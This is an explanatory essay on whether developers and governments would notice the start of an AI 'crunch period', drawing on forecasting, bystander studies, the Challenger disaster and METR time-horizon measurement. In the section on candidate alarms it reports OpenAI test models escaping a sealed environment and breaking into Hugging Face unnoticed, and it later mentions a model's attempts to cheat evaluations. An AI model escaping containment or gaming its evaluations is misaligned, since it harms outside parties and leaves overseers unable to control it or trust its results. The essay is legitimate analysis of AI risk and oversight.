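# Whether developers and governments would recognise the start of an AI crunch period in time

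## What is the crunch period, and what would count as recognising it?

The crunch period is a possible, perhaps short, stage in AI development when AI systems can greatly accelerate AI research but people can still steer the outcome. The idea comes from researchers who fear that advanced AI could escape human control or put very destructive weapons in many hands. They expect most of that danger to build up fast once AI does much of the work of making better AI. Many of them have plans for getting through the period safely, mostly based on the assumption that somebody will notice when it begins.

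Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, calls the period "crunch time". In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with a podcast, she said it starts around the point when AI has fully or almost fully automated research and development (R&D) at the leading AI company, and ends when AI systems become too powerful for anyone to control. Nobody knows how long it would last. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarised her view as perhaps a year or less, though she also mentioned two years and six years.

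People who follow the field closely already disagree about whether the crunch period has started. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance of near-complete automation of AI R&D by the end of that year in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Seven weeks later, she wrote in the newsletter's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. She had just come third among more than 400 entrants in an AI forecasting contest. That spring, the podcaster Nathan Labenz re-ran an interview with her and wrote in The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* that crunch time was "arguably here now".

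### Why AI research is the marker

An AI system can be very good at mathematics or medicine without starting the crunch period. AI research is different because its results improve the process that produced them. A better architecture, training method or source of data makes the next model more capable, or lets the company run more copies of it on the same chips. If the model can itself do research, the company then has more and better research labour, and the next improvement comes sooner.

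People limit the speed of the loop as long as they do essential parts of the work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore put the critical threshold at systems that could do the job of any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. They argue that soon after reaching this threshold, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today.

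Whether progress then keeps speeding up depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has had to grow to sustain that improvement. They find that the first rate probably exceeds the second. If so, each round of improvement adds more research labour than the next round needs, and the result is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop that compresses years of progress into months or less. If the second rate is higher, progress speeds up briefly and then slows. The measurement is rough because it uses the number of human researchers to represent effort. Many AI copies sharing a fixed stock of chips might each get far less done, since researchers need chips to run experiments. Eth and Davidson discuss this objection and think that more efficient experiments could get round it.

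Automating AI research would also make the change harder to see. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop of people from frontier AI companies (the ones building the most capable systems), government, academia and civil society. It warns that as AI takes over more of the research, people inside the companies will understand less of it, and everybody will have less time to notice new capabilities and respond. The participants differed widely on how likely a runaway loop is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and that preparation should start now.

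### What depends on noticing

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that, by default, almost all the AI labour at the leading companies would go into making still better AI. She wants to redirect as much of it as possible to protection. AI systems would work on keeping the next generation of AI honest and controllable, patching security holes before attackers find them, detecting new pathogens and producing countermeasures, and helping governments reach agreements. She would also slow the transition down. If a clear early warning showed that the world was one year away from vastly superhuman AI, she would vote to stretch that year to ten or more. She sees redirecting labour and slowing down as one continuous choice, since a company could put any share of its AI labour, from none to all, into further AI progress. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar "sweet spot",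 where AI can radically improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, though he is unsure that people will get to use it, especially for long.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say, in some form, that they will use AI to make later AI safe. In the interview, published in February 2026, Wiblin noted that none of the companies had committed to redirecting a specific amount of AI labour. Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies redirect too little. For example, a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might put only 100 of them on safety. A company that redirects its labour alone also falls behind its rivals, so it has little reason to act until they accept that the time has come. The plan therefore needs someone credible to say when it has.

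This is why recognition matters most to people in the middle of the debate, who think the risk is serious but manageable. Economists who expect AI to keep growth at its usual 2% a year don't expect such a period at all. If an AI system went from useful to superintelligent within days or weeks, recognising the start would not help, and Cotra concedes that her plan would not work. Her plan needs a window that people can see coming and that lasts at least six months or a year without any special effort to slow down. It also needs AI systems that are good at something besides AI research. She can imagine systems with such narrow skills that everyone knows time is short but nobody can use them for defence.

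### The case against waiting for a sign

Some people who share the worry think it is a mistake to watch for the start of the crunch period. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against counting on any future alarm. It argues that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive and learn from. A survivable disaster would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and developers could blame it on misuse, or even on the model not being clever enough. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts a warning as successful only if it leads to effective action, and considers it quite plausible that none will.

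Katja Grace makes a more practical argument in *AI pause*, an essay from mid-2026. Governments cannot halt AI development as soon as they decide to, so the danger would keep growing while they tried. A first pause would also put in place the means to carry out a second. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that human-level AI will be worth so much money that stopping will only get harder. A pause also becomes harder to enforce if one person in a garage with the latest model can do research that used to take a team of PhDs.

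There are decent replies. One commenter on Grace's essay argued that the US government, if it had the will, could tell the big American developers to stop, then work out the details later. Another gave about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one less likely, for instance because the early pause looked needless or let China catch up. Dickens concedes that job losses might turn the public against AI enough to make a later pause easier.

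Cotra also wants work to start early on anything with a long lead time, such as stockpiling protective equipment or getting people used to the idea of a US–China agreement to slow down. The dispute is therefore over whether the most drastic measures, above all a pause, should wait for a signal. Advocates of an immediate pause do not entirely avoid this problem, because they have to persuade other people, who will ask how close the danger is. Dickens admits in a footnote that by the time a pause is politically feasible, "as soon as possible" may already mean "at human level".

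### What there is to recognise

The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted by a commenter under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, said that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The start of the crunch period is also a conclusion, since nobody will observe it directly. People will observe test scores, research results and the habits of engineers, and could infer any of several things from them.

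One is that AI is nearing human research ability. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines milestones for this by imagining what would happen if people vanished from the work:

- **Adequacy:** AI systems on their own could make some progress, however slow and painful. Farm machinery, for comparison, has never got this far; without people it would just sit there.
- **Parity:** removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the people would.
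- **Supremacy:** progress would go faster without the people, as in chess, where a human partner is now dead weight.

Cotra's January forecast used a related test, which asks whether progress would slow by less than 25% if the leading company dismissed its entire technical staff. She calls the figure arbitrary and places this threshold somewhat beyond parity. The definitions are clear enough, but they all describe an experiment that no company is going to run. Cotra expects that people won't easily be able to tell when adequacy arrives, because nobody would bother to hand research over to AI systems that could just barely manage it alone. In 2026 she thought adequacy was very close, and she would not have been totally shocked to learn that it had already arrived.

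Another thing to recognise is acceleration, meaning that AI capabilities are improving some number of times faster than in a stated earlier period. A company can look for this in its results without dismissing anyone. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a company seeing itself discover insights faster than before would be a very late but very clear signal. It still wouldn't show that AI was the cause, since more chips or more staff can also speed up progress.

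An even stronger claim is that AI progress has become a runaway loop, in which each gain makes the next one come faster. This claim would best justify drastic action, but it is likely to be the last one anyone can prove. Acceleration alone does not establish it, because a one-off doubling of the pace and the opening months of an intelligence explosion could look the same for some time. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data may not settle the matter, because both optimists and sceptics about automation can explain away results that contradict their views, and that it may be difficult either to detect an explosion in advance or to rule one out.

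### Who has to recognise it

A change is legible to someone when the evidence they have is good enough to act on, so the same change can be legible to one group and invisible to another. Researchers at a frontier company may notice it in their daily work. Executives see the totals and control the computing budget. Outside evaluators see what the company lets them test, officials see what the law or the company gives them, and the public sees products and news. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) quotes a post by Stephen McAleer, then a safety researcher at OpenAI. He suggested that outsiders might find progress harder to track while AI is automating AI research, and that it would become obvious to everyone only when AI began to automate the rest of the economy.

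What people know about each other's knowledge also matters. If one team sees that its models have sped up its work and tells no one, the knowledge is private. If the news spreads as rumour, many people may believe it, but none can point to anything official. Cotra says that rumours at San Francisco tech parties cannot move decisions in Washington, London or Brussels, or support very costly measures. She thinks society needs common knowledge for that, meaning that everyone concerned knows and knows that the others know.

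She compares this to Joe Biden's 2024 debate performance, which set off weeks of public argument that ended with him leaving the presidential race. She thinks a small group with formal authority would have found it very hard to bring about the same result. For the same reason, she would rather see companies publish their data than send it only to a government office, where even 50 people might struggle to interpret it fast enough and get others to listen. If a prominent sceptic such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan changed his mind after looking at public data, that would be more persuasive than any confidential briefing.

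People who believe the crunch period has begun may still fail to act. Wiblin told Cotra that if he ran a large foundation and saw early signs of an intelligence explosion, he could imagine hesitating for a long time for fear of spending $10 billion on a mistake. Cotra agreed. At Open Philanthropy, the funder where she then worked (now Coefficient Giving), a grant proposal usually started with a junior employee and went through two to four layers of approval, a process poorly suited to committing a billion dollars quickly.

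### Misses and false alarms

Anyone judging whether the crunch period has started can make two kinds of error. A miss occurs when the period starts and nobody raises the alarm. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* attributes the slow response to COVID-19 partly to this kind of failure, because governments did not see that the outbreak had already crossed a threshold. A false alarm, raised when the period has not started, wastes money and damages credibility.

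An invented example shows how the two are linked. Suppose the chance that the crunch period starts in a given quarter is 5%. An indicator fires 80% of the time when it has started and 10% of the time when it has not. In 1,000 such quarters the results would look like this:

| | Indicator fires | Indicator stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period has started | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Period has not started | 95 | 855 | 950 |
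| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real, so an alarm raises the probability from 5% to about 30%:

(0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

When the indicator raises no alarm, the probability that a crunch period has started falls to about 1%. Although the indicator is good, most of its alarms are false because a crunch period starts in so few quarters.

An official worried about false alarms would still have to expect about two of them in five quiet years, and they would not show that the indicator was broken. Insisting on near-certainty would not solve the problem. For a single alarm to give 90% confidence that a crunch period had started, with the same 80% chance of catching a real start, the indicator could fire wrongly only about once in 50 years. Nobody has watched an AI indicator for long enough to know that it is that reliable. A second indicator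 would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first one's, because two alarms together would raise the probability of a real start to about 77%. In practice, two measures of AI progress will often be wrong for the same reason.

The official can match the response to the odds. If the alarm has a 30% chance of being real, a measure is worth taking when its benefit in a real alarm is more than about 2.4 times its harm in a false one. Demanding internal data from the companies or sending in evaluators should easily pass that test. A year-long halt to development might pass too, but only for someone who thinks that missing the crunch period would be disastrous and that a halt would work. The official can also state the odds when raising the alarm, so that a quiet year afterwards does not look like a blunder. Waiting for the very clear signal that Cotra describes would mean fewer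 false alarms, but she says it comes very late, and if the whole window lasts a year or less, waiting would use up time that her plan needs.

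## Would people react to signs that arrive gradually and without a clear alarm?

The official in that example hears an alarm, but in 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AI will never set one off. He was answering people who planned to take artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously once some future event showed that it was close. AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, is a broader milestone than automating AI research, but anyone waiting for an unmistakable sign of either is assuming that one will come.

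### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky argues that smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, because most alarms are false. Yet people hesitate when they see smoke and walk out when an alarm rings. If they were weighing the chance of a fire, they would do the reverse. He concludes that they are afraid of looking foolish. When an alarm rings, everybody hears it and knows that everybody else hears it, so nobody loses face by leaving. Cotra wants this kind of common knowledge for AI.

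Yudkowsky expects AI to give many warning signs, but no single event that works as a clear alarm. The people who know most about a technology determine how soon it arrives, while everyone else, including most scientists in the field, judges from average knowledge. Even the leading researchers judge how far away it is by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. Famous tests don't settle whether AGI is near, because when a machine passes one, people learn partly that the test was easier than it looked. Some leading researchers had said what would convince them that AGI was near, such as seeing how to build it with the tools they already had. Yudkowsky thought they would see that only at the very end.

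The evidence stays open to argument until very late, so anyone who waits for the experts to agree will act too late or never. Yudkowsky suggests a test for people who find a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years too uncertain to act on. They should imagine that everyone else on Earth also put the chance at 50% and agreed on what to do about it. If acting then feels easy, something other than the uncertain date was holding them back.

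### The smoke-filled room

This account of how people behave is based on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked people to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, released white smoke through a wall vent, and watched through a one-way mirror to see who would report it.

| Who was in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
|---|---|
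| One participant alone | 75% |
| One participant with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |
| Three real participants | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

The groups of three real participants should have done best, because if each person had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored the others, somebody would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). According to an online psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, people working alone noticed the smoke in about 5 seconds, while in groups it took more than 20 seconds for anyone to notice.

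The textbook attributes the result to pluralistic ignorance. Each person is unsure, looks to the others for guidance, sees them sitting calmly, and decides that nothing is wrong, without realising that the others are doing the same. This could plausibly happen among governments too. A minister may be reassured by how calm other governments seem, without realising that their ministers are reassured by the apparent calm of hers.

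Latané and Darley also found that people hold back when they can't see each other. In another experiment, participants talked over an intercom and heard one of the others apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were also listening. The likely cause is that each person leaves the job to someone else. That could happen with AI even if nobody felt embarrassed, since a government may assume that the company or another government is dealing with the problem.

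Later research found limits to this effect. CNM's textbook describes a 2011 review of more than 100 studies, which found that people helped less when others were present, but that the difference shrank when the need was clear. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* reports that in violent or dangerous emergencies, the presence of others can even make people more likely to step in. In CCTV footage of public violence from three countries, somebody intervened in 9 out of 10 incidents. So groups mainly fail to act when the danger is ambiguous. Yudkowsky predicts that the signs of danger from AI will be ambiguous, so these findings offer little comfort if he is right. A better reason to doubt that the bystander effect applies to AI is that the smoke experiment lasted minutes and involved strangers, whereas people have had years to argue about AI, collect evidence and organise.

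### Do people need an alarm?

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) says she forcefully agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, but not with his account of alarms. She points out that people often ignore real fire alarms. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm also rang. The person who was alone got up to investigate, while the people sitting with calm actors stayed put. Nobody wrote the rerun up as a study, so it is only an anecdote. She also cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. By some accounts, diners who could hear the alarm and smell the smoke thought they had time to finish their meals.

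In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm mostly waited for instructions, then left promptly when a person in a vest told them to go. Grace thinks alarms work partly through this kind of authority, because someone has already decided, without fear of looking silly, that everybody must leave when the bell rings. People have to build alarms, so we shouldn't expect AI progress to supply one by itself. She suggests choosing measurable benchmarks early, getting respected bodies to agree on what they mean, and deciding in advance what to do when AI reaches them.

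Grace also thinks people can become worried without any alarm. For example, one person asks whether anybody else smells something, another agrees, a third goes to look, and each step makes the next less awkward. She notes that concern about the ozone layer and about early genetic engineering grew in roughly this way. So did concern about AI. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that she helped run, half the respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at about 5% or more.

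She isn't sure that fear of looking scared is the main obstacle, because she would find it just as hard to leave a room full of people if she saw hundred-dollar bills falling outside the window. Many people dislike doing anything that the people around them aren't doing, and a single companion can be enough to get them to act.

I find the crux in the timing.

 

Concern that builds step by step takes time to lead to action. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases could destroy ozone, and in 1987 governments agreed the treaty to phase them out. If the crunch period lasts a year or two, the same process would have to run several times faster, or be well advanced before the period begins. Grace admits in a footnote that she suspects the moment for coordinated action on AI will come too late.

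Some years before this exchange, Grace had asked whether human-level AI would come as a surprise. She thought people worried about AI should use the answer to decide what to do now. If many people will see it coming, somebody will do the most urgent work when the time comes, so early effort should go into projects that take a long time, such as building better institutions. If it will surprise nearly everyone, the few who anticipate it have to do the most important work themselves. She proposed low-effort ways to find out, such as checking how well specialists predict developments in their own fields and how often technologies improve in sudden jumps. Her very preliminary results suggested that jumps are rare, which would mean plenty of warning signs, each only slightly stronger than the one before.

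### Candidate alarms since 2022

In April 2022, a member of the effective altruism (EA) movement, many of whose members worry about AI, published a post titled *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*. He soon withdrew it, called it rash, and told readers to trust his opinions less in future, though he stood by his estimate of how soon human-level AI might arrive. Sounding an alarm early was embarrassing even among people who shared his worry.

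OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that some people saw it as a partial alarm, because it made the public aware of what AI could do and much more work on safety followed. The release also set off a race to build rival products, which was not the reaction that people hoping for an alarm wanted.

Two open letters followed in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked developers to stop training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies did. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up a government institute to test advanced models.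 Grace thinks a famous scientist declaring AI a problem does more to remove embarrassment than a technical advance does, so the letters fit her idea of an alarm better than any test result. They made the subject respectable and helped create new institutions, but they did not stop any training.

The strongest candidate for a clear alarm came in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported that no OpenAI employee directed the attack and that nobody there knew of it for several days. He called it the kind of "warning shot" that safety advocates had long worried about.

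The industry reacted within a week but did not slow down. Dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Many of them also signed a letter urging the US government not to ban models that anyone can download. Safety advocates, by contrast, feared that downloadable models would soon be able to carry out similar attacks and that users could remove their safeguards.

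Politicians took longer to react, with the Republican senator Josh Hawley opening an investigation about seven weeks after the news broke. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that the two parties made separate demands for information. That month the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were also calling for slower development, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

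By Yudkowsky's standard, part of the alarm worked, because a senator was no longer afraid of looking foolish in public. Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Senator Hawley cited recent warnings of existential risk to support his inquiry. But people still disagreed about what to do. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators split over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead. Bolt (2026) reported in *Even After an AI Cyberattack* that the head of Hugging Face, which was attacked, thought existing computer-crime laws were probably enough. Grace had foreseen this difficulty. Everybody knows what to do when a fire bell rings, but for many other dangers, even people who agree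 that it is time to act disagree about what to do.

The break-in showed that capable agents could slip out of their developer's control and do damage. It was not a sign that the crunch period had started, because it did not show how much AI was speeding up AI research. That research could accelerate a great deal without any agent breaking into anything.

### How people get used to warning signs

People react less even to strong signs if the signs keep appearing and nothing terrible happens. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened in a competent organisation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because rubber rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers first found damage to these rings after the second shuttle flight, in 1981.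 The design allowed for no damage, but the shuttle had returned safely, so they studied the damage, decided that a margin of safety remained and classed it as an acceptable risk. They then accepted similar damage on later flights, and when they found worse damage, they used the same reasoning to raise the limit again.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, managers mostly followed the rules, and that was how the danger came to look normal. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that it was too cold to fly, but their evidence seemed weak compared with the years of flights they themselves had approved.

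AI developers face similar conditions. They work under commercial pressure, and most new models arrive without disaster. A researcher who compares a new model with last month's sees a small step, even if the same model would have astonished her two years earlier. Hawley called it reckless that OpenAI went on testing after it had detected the behaviour. The continued testing could be normalisation, but it does not prove it on its own. The AI case is harder in one respect, because NASA's engineers had a written design standard that the damage violated, while nobody has an agreed standard for how much of its own research a company should hand to AI. Companies can also reword the thresholds they set themselves as their models approach them.

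People also tend to stop regarding an ability as a sign of real intelligence once a machine has it, as happened with chess and Go. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that in a version of the Turing test, judges who chatted with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. Few people treated the result as a turning point. Yudkowsky defends part of this habit, since a machine that masters chess by narrow methods shows that chess needed less general intelligence than people had thought. The danger is that people will dismiss every new result this way, including those that narrow methods could not explain.

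### Two measurements from climate research

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) compared local temperatures across the continental United States with more than 2 billion Twitter posts to measure how fast unusual weather comes to seem normal. People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and time of year, but the effect faded if such temperatures recurred. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. The mood of the posts still worsened in extreme temperatures, so people had stopped remarking on the weather without having got used to it.

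The two-to-eight-year figure may not apply to AI. If people need years to reset their idea of normal, a crunch period of several months would be too short for them to adjust, and they would notice the change. If adjustment depends on the number of encounters, people who use AI all day could adjust within weeks. Moore and colleagues' data are not enough to tell which is true for AI. The study also measured what people chose to mention, which is very different from what a government would do.

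In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Dubey and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to make gradual change easier to notice. Some participants saw a graph of a town's winter temperatures. Others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each winter, a yes-or-no record of the same warming trend. Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake record judged the impact of climate change to be greater by 0.40 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time. Follow-up experiments suggested that the yes-or-no record works by creating an illusion of a sudden shift.

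A developer could publish something similar for AI, such as whether each new model completed a fixed research project without human help. Officials might grasp that more easily than a slowly rising score. But the developer would have to keep repeating the same test, because people usually move on once an AI milestone is reached, whereas a lake either freezes or doesn't every winter. The illusion of a sudden change is a bigger problem. Climate communicators already know that the trend is real and want people to take it seriously, but whether AI research has suddenly sped up is in dispute, so a chart that makes steady progress look like a jump could cause a false alarm.

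### Concern has risen, but in steps

Concern about AI has not faded as the systems have improved, although it should have if people simply got used to AI. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. It had reached 52% by August 2023 and was still 50% in 2025.

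These figures give some support to both Grace and Yudkowsky. The public became more worried without any agreed proof of danger, and stayed worried. But almost all of the rise came in a single step after ChatGPT and the open letters, and worry did not increase further over two more years of rapid AI improvement. Pew's question also covers everything from job losses to fake videos, so people who say they are worried might not recognise an acceleration in AI research.

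Pew recorded the jump up to eight months after ChatGPT's release, and the Senate investigation began about seven weeks after a break-in that immediately made headlines. If a crunch period lasted a year or less, a reaction that took eight months would use up most of it, even if the sign that prompted it came on the first day.

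## How can uneven abilities hide how close AI is to human research ability?

To react at the start of the crunch period, a government would have to recognise that it had started, and test results are confusing evidence of that. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The same autumn, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that two leading models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Researchers call this capability profile uneven or "jagged", meaning that a system beats experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easier.

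When abilities are this uneven, AI does not reach "human level" at a single moment. It might pass the best people at writing code several years before it passes them at choosing which experiments to run. Even if both read the results correctly, someone who cares mainly about code would announce human-level AI at the start of those years, while someone waiting for a system that could replace a researcher would announce it at the end.

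Cotra's definition of parity avoids this problem because it depends on what would happen if the human researchers left. If AI did nine tenths of the work brilliantly but couldn't do the rest at all, progress would stop when they left, so AI would be short of parity however high its average score was.

### The last tasks set the pace

A formula from computer engineering, known as Amdahl's law, shows how much the leftover tasks matter. Let f be the share of the work that AI takes over, measured by the time it used to take, and let s be how many times faster that share now runs:

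overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Take a project that used to need 100 days, and an AI that is 100 times faster than people at whatever it can do:

| Share automated | Days of human work | Days of AI work | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | about 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 | about 9 times |
| 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 | about 50 times |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 times |

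If AI can do 50% of the work in a 100-day research project, even an infinitely fast AI would only double the pace, because people would still need 50 days for the rest. Each extra percentage point adds far more speed as AI's share of the work approaches 100%. For an AI that works 100 times as fast as people, going from 50% to 51% barely changes the speed-up, while going from 98% to 99% raises it from about 34 times to about 50.

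Suppose AI takes over another ten percentage points of the work every year, starting from 50%. Anyone counting automated tasks would see steady growth throughout, but the speed-up would grow from 2 times to 9 over the first four years and then jump to 100 in the fifth.

Research speed jumps only if AI automates the last tasks as quickly as the earlier ones. If the last tasks are harder, and AI halves the share of work left to humans each year, research speed roughly doubles each year until it nears the AI's own limit. But several of the last tasks might depend on one missing ability, such as judging which ideas are promising, and then a single new model could take over all of them at once.

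The formula assumes a fixed mix of tasks, all of them essential. It also assumes that people freed from automated tasks move to the others without losing time, and that the AI's work is as good as theirs and needs no checking. In practice, researchers would change the mix. If experiments became easy to set up, they might run many more and spend less time planning each one, so the early speed-up could be larger than the formula predicts. Having to check the AI's work would reduce the speed-up.

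Waiting time could matter even more. If training runs that nobody can shorten take up 20 of the 100 days, the speed-up cannot exceed 5 times, and most of the late jump disappears. The formula also describes uplift, the amount of research that gets done, and AI capabilities might improve by less if good ideas are getting harder to find.

A lot therefore depends on how much of AI research AI still cannot do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that it is not much. His May 2026 newsletter essay, *Automating AI Research*, collects results from tests of the engineering side of the job. In one test, AI has to reproduce published findings from a paper's code. The best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In another, Anthropic's models had to make the training of a small language model run faster. They achieved a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025 and a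 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

Clark concluded that AI can automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but was less sure about research. He thinks automating engineering may be enough, because the field mostly advances by scaling up a working system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Under the formula, the possible speed-up depends heavily on the share of the work that AI can't automate. If that share is 5%, the speed-up can reach about 17 times, but if it is 20%, the same AI allows only about 5 times.

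### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR introduced the best-known measure of AI progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. To find it, METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

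chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

An AI's success can vary widely even among software tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the AI can work alone for two hours.

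The measure also becomes less reliable as models improve, because METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to tell how good it is. By early 2026 its hardest tasks took people about 30 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR put that model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but few good programmers can spare a month for a 160-hour task, and timing one person on it would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour.

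In May 2026, METR warned that its time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat.

Even if time horizons were measured precisely, equal proportional increases would not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A burst of progress on METR's chart might partly reflect a range where longer tasks are barely harder for AI.

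The harshest published criticism of METR's chart concerns its figures for how long the tasks take humans. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin estimates that METR had about three successful human attempts per task, mostly by people its staff knew, and objects to METR paying them by the hour. METR's own engineers did a sample of tasks from their codebase 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers. The chart's error bars don't include uncertainty about the human times. Witkin concludes that nobody can learn anything meaningful from the measure and that people should stop using it.

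The exact hours on the chart matter a great deal to someone trying to date the crunch period. METR's 2025 analysis found that horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, if horizons are 5 to 18 times too long for an expert who knows the codebase, AI would seem to reach any given length of expert work 16 to 29 months before it really did. Some readers replied that the exact hours hardly matter because people use the chart for its steady exponential trend, which is a fair defence of the chart as evidence of rapid progress.

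Witkin adds that the trend itself could be wrong, since experts may save proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones. Another reader pointed out that METR had since found exponential trends outside software too, and asked critics to make testable predictions. METR did find similar trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

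### One score from many tests

A capability index is meant to be less dependent on any single set of tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that people can compare models from different years even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the usual statistics for a similar index made from maths questions:

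chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Each model has an ability θ. Each question has a difficulty b and a slope a, which measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the results together.

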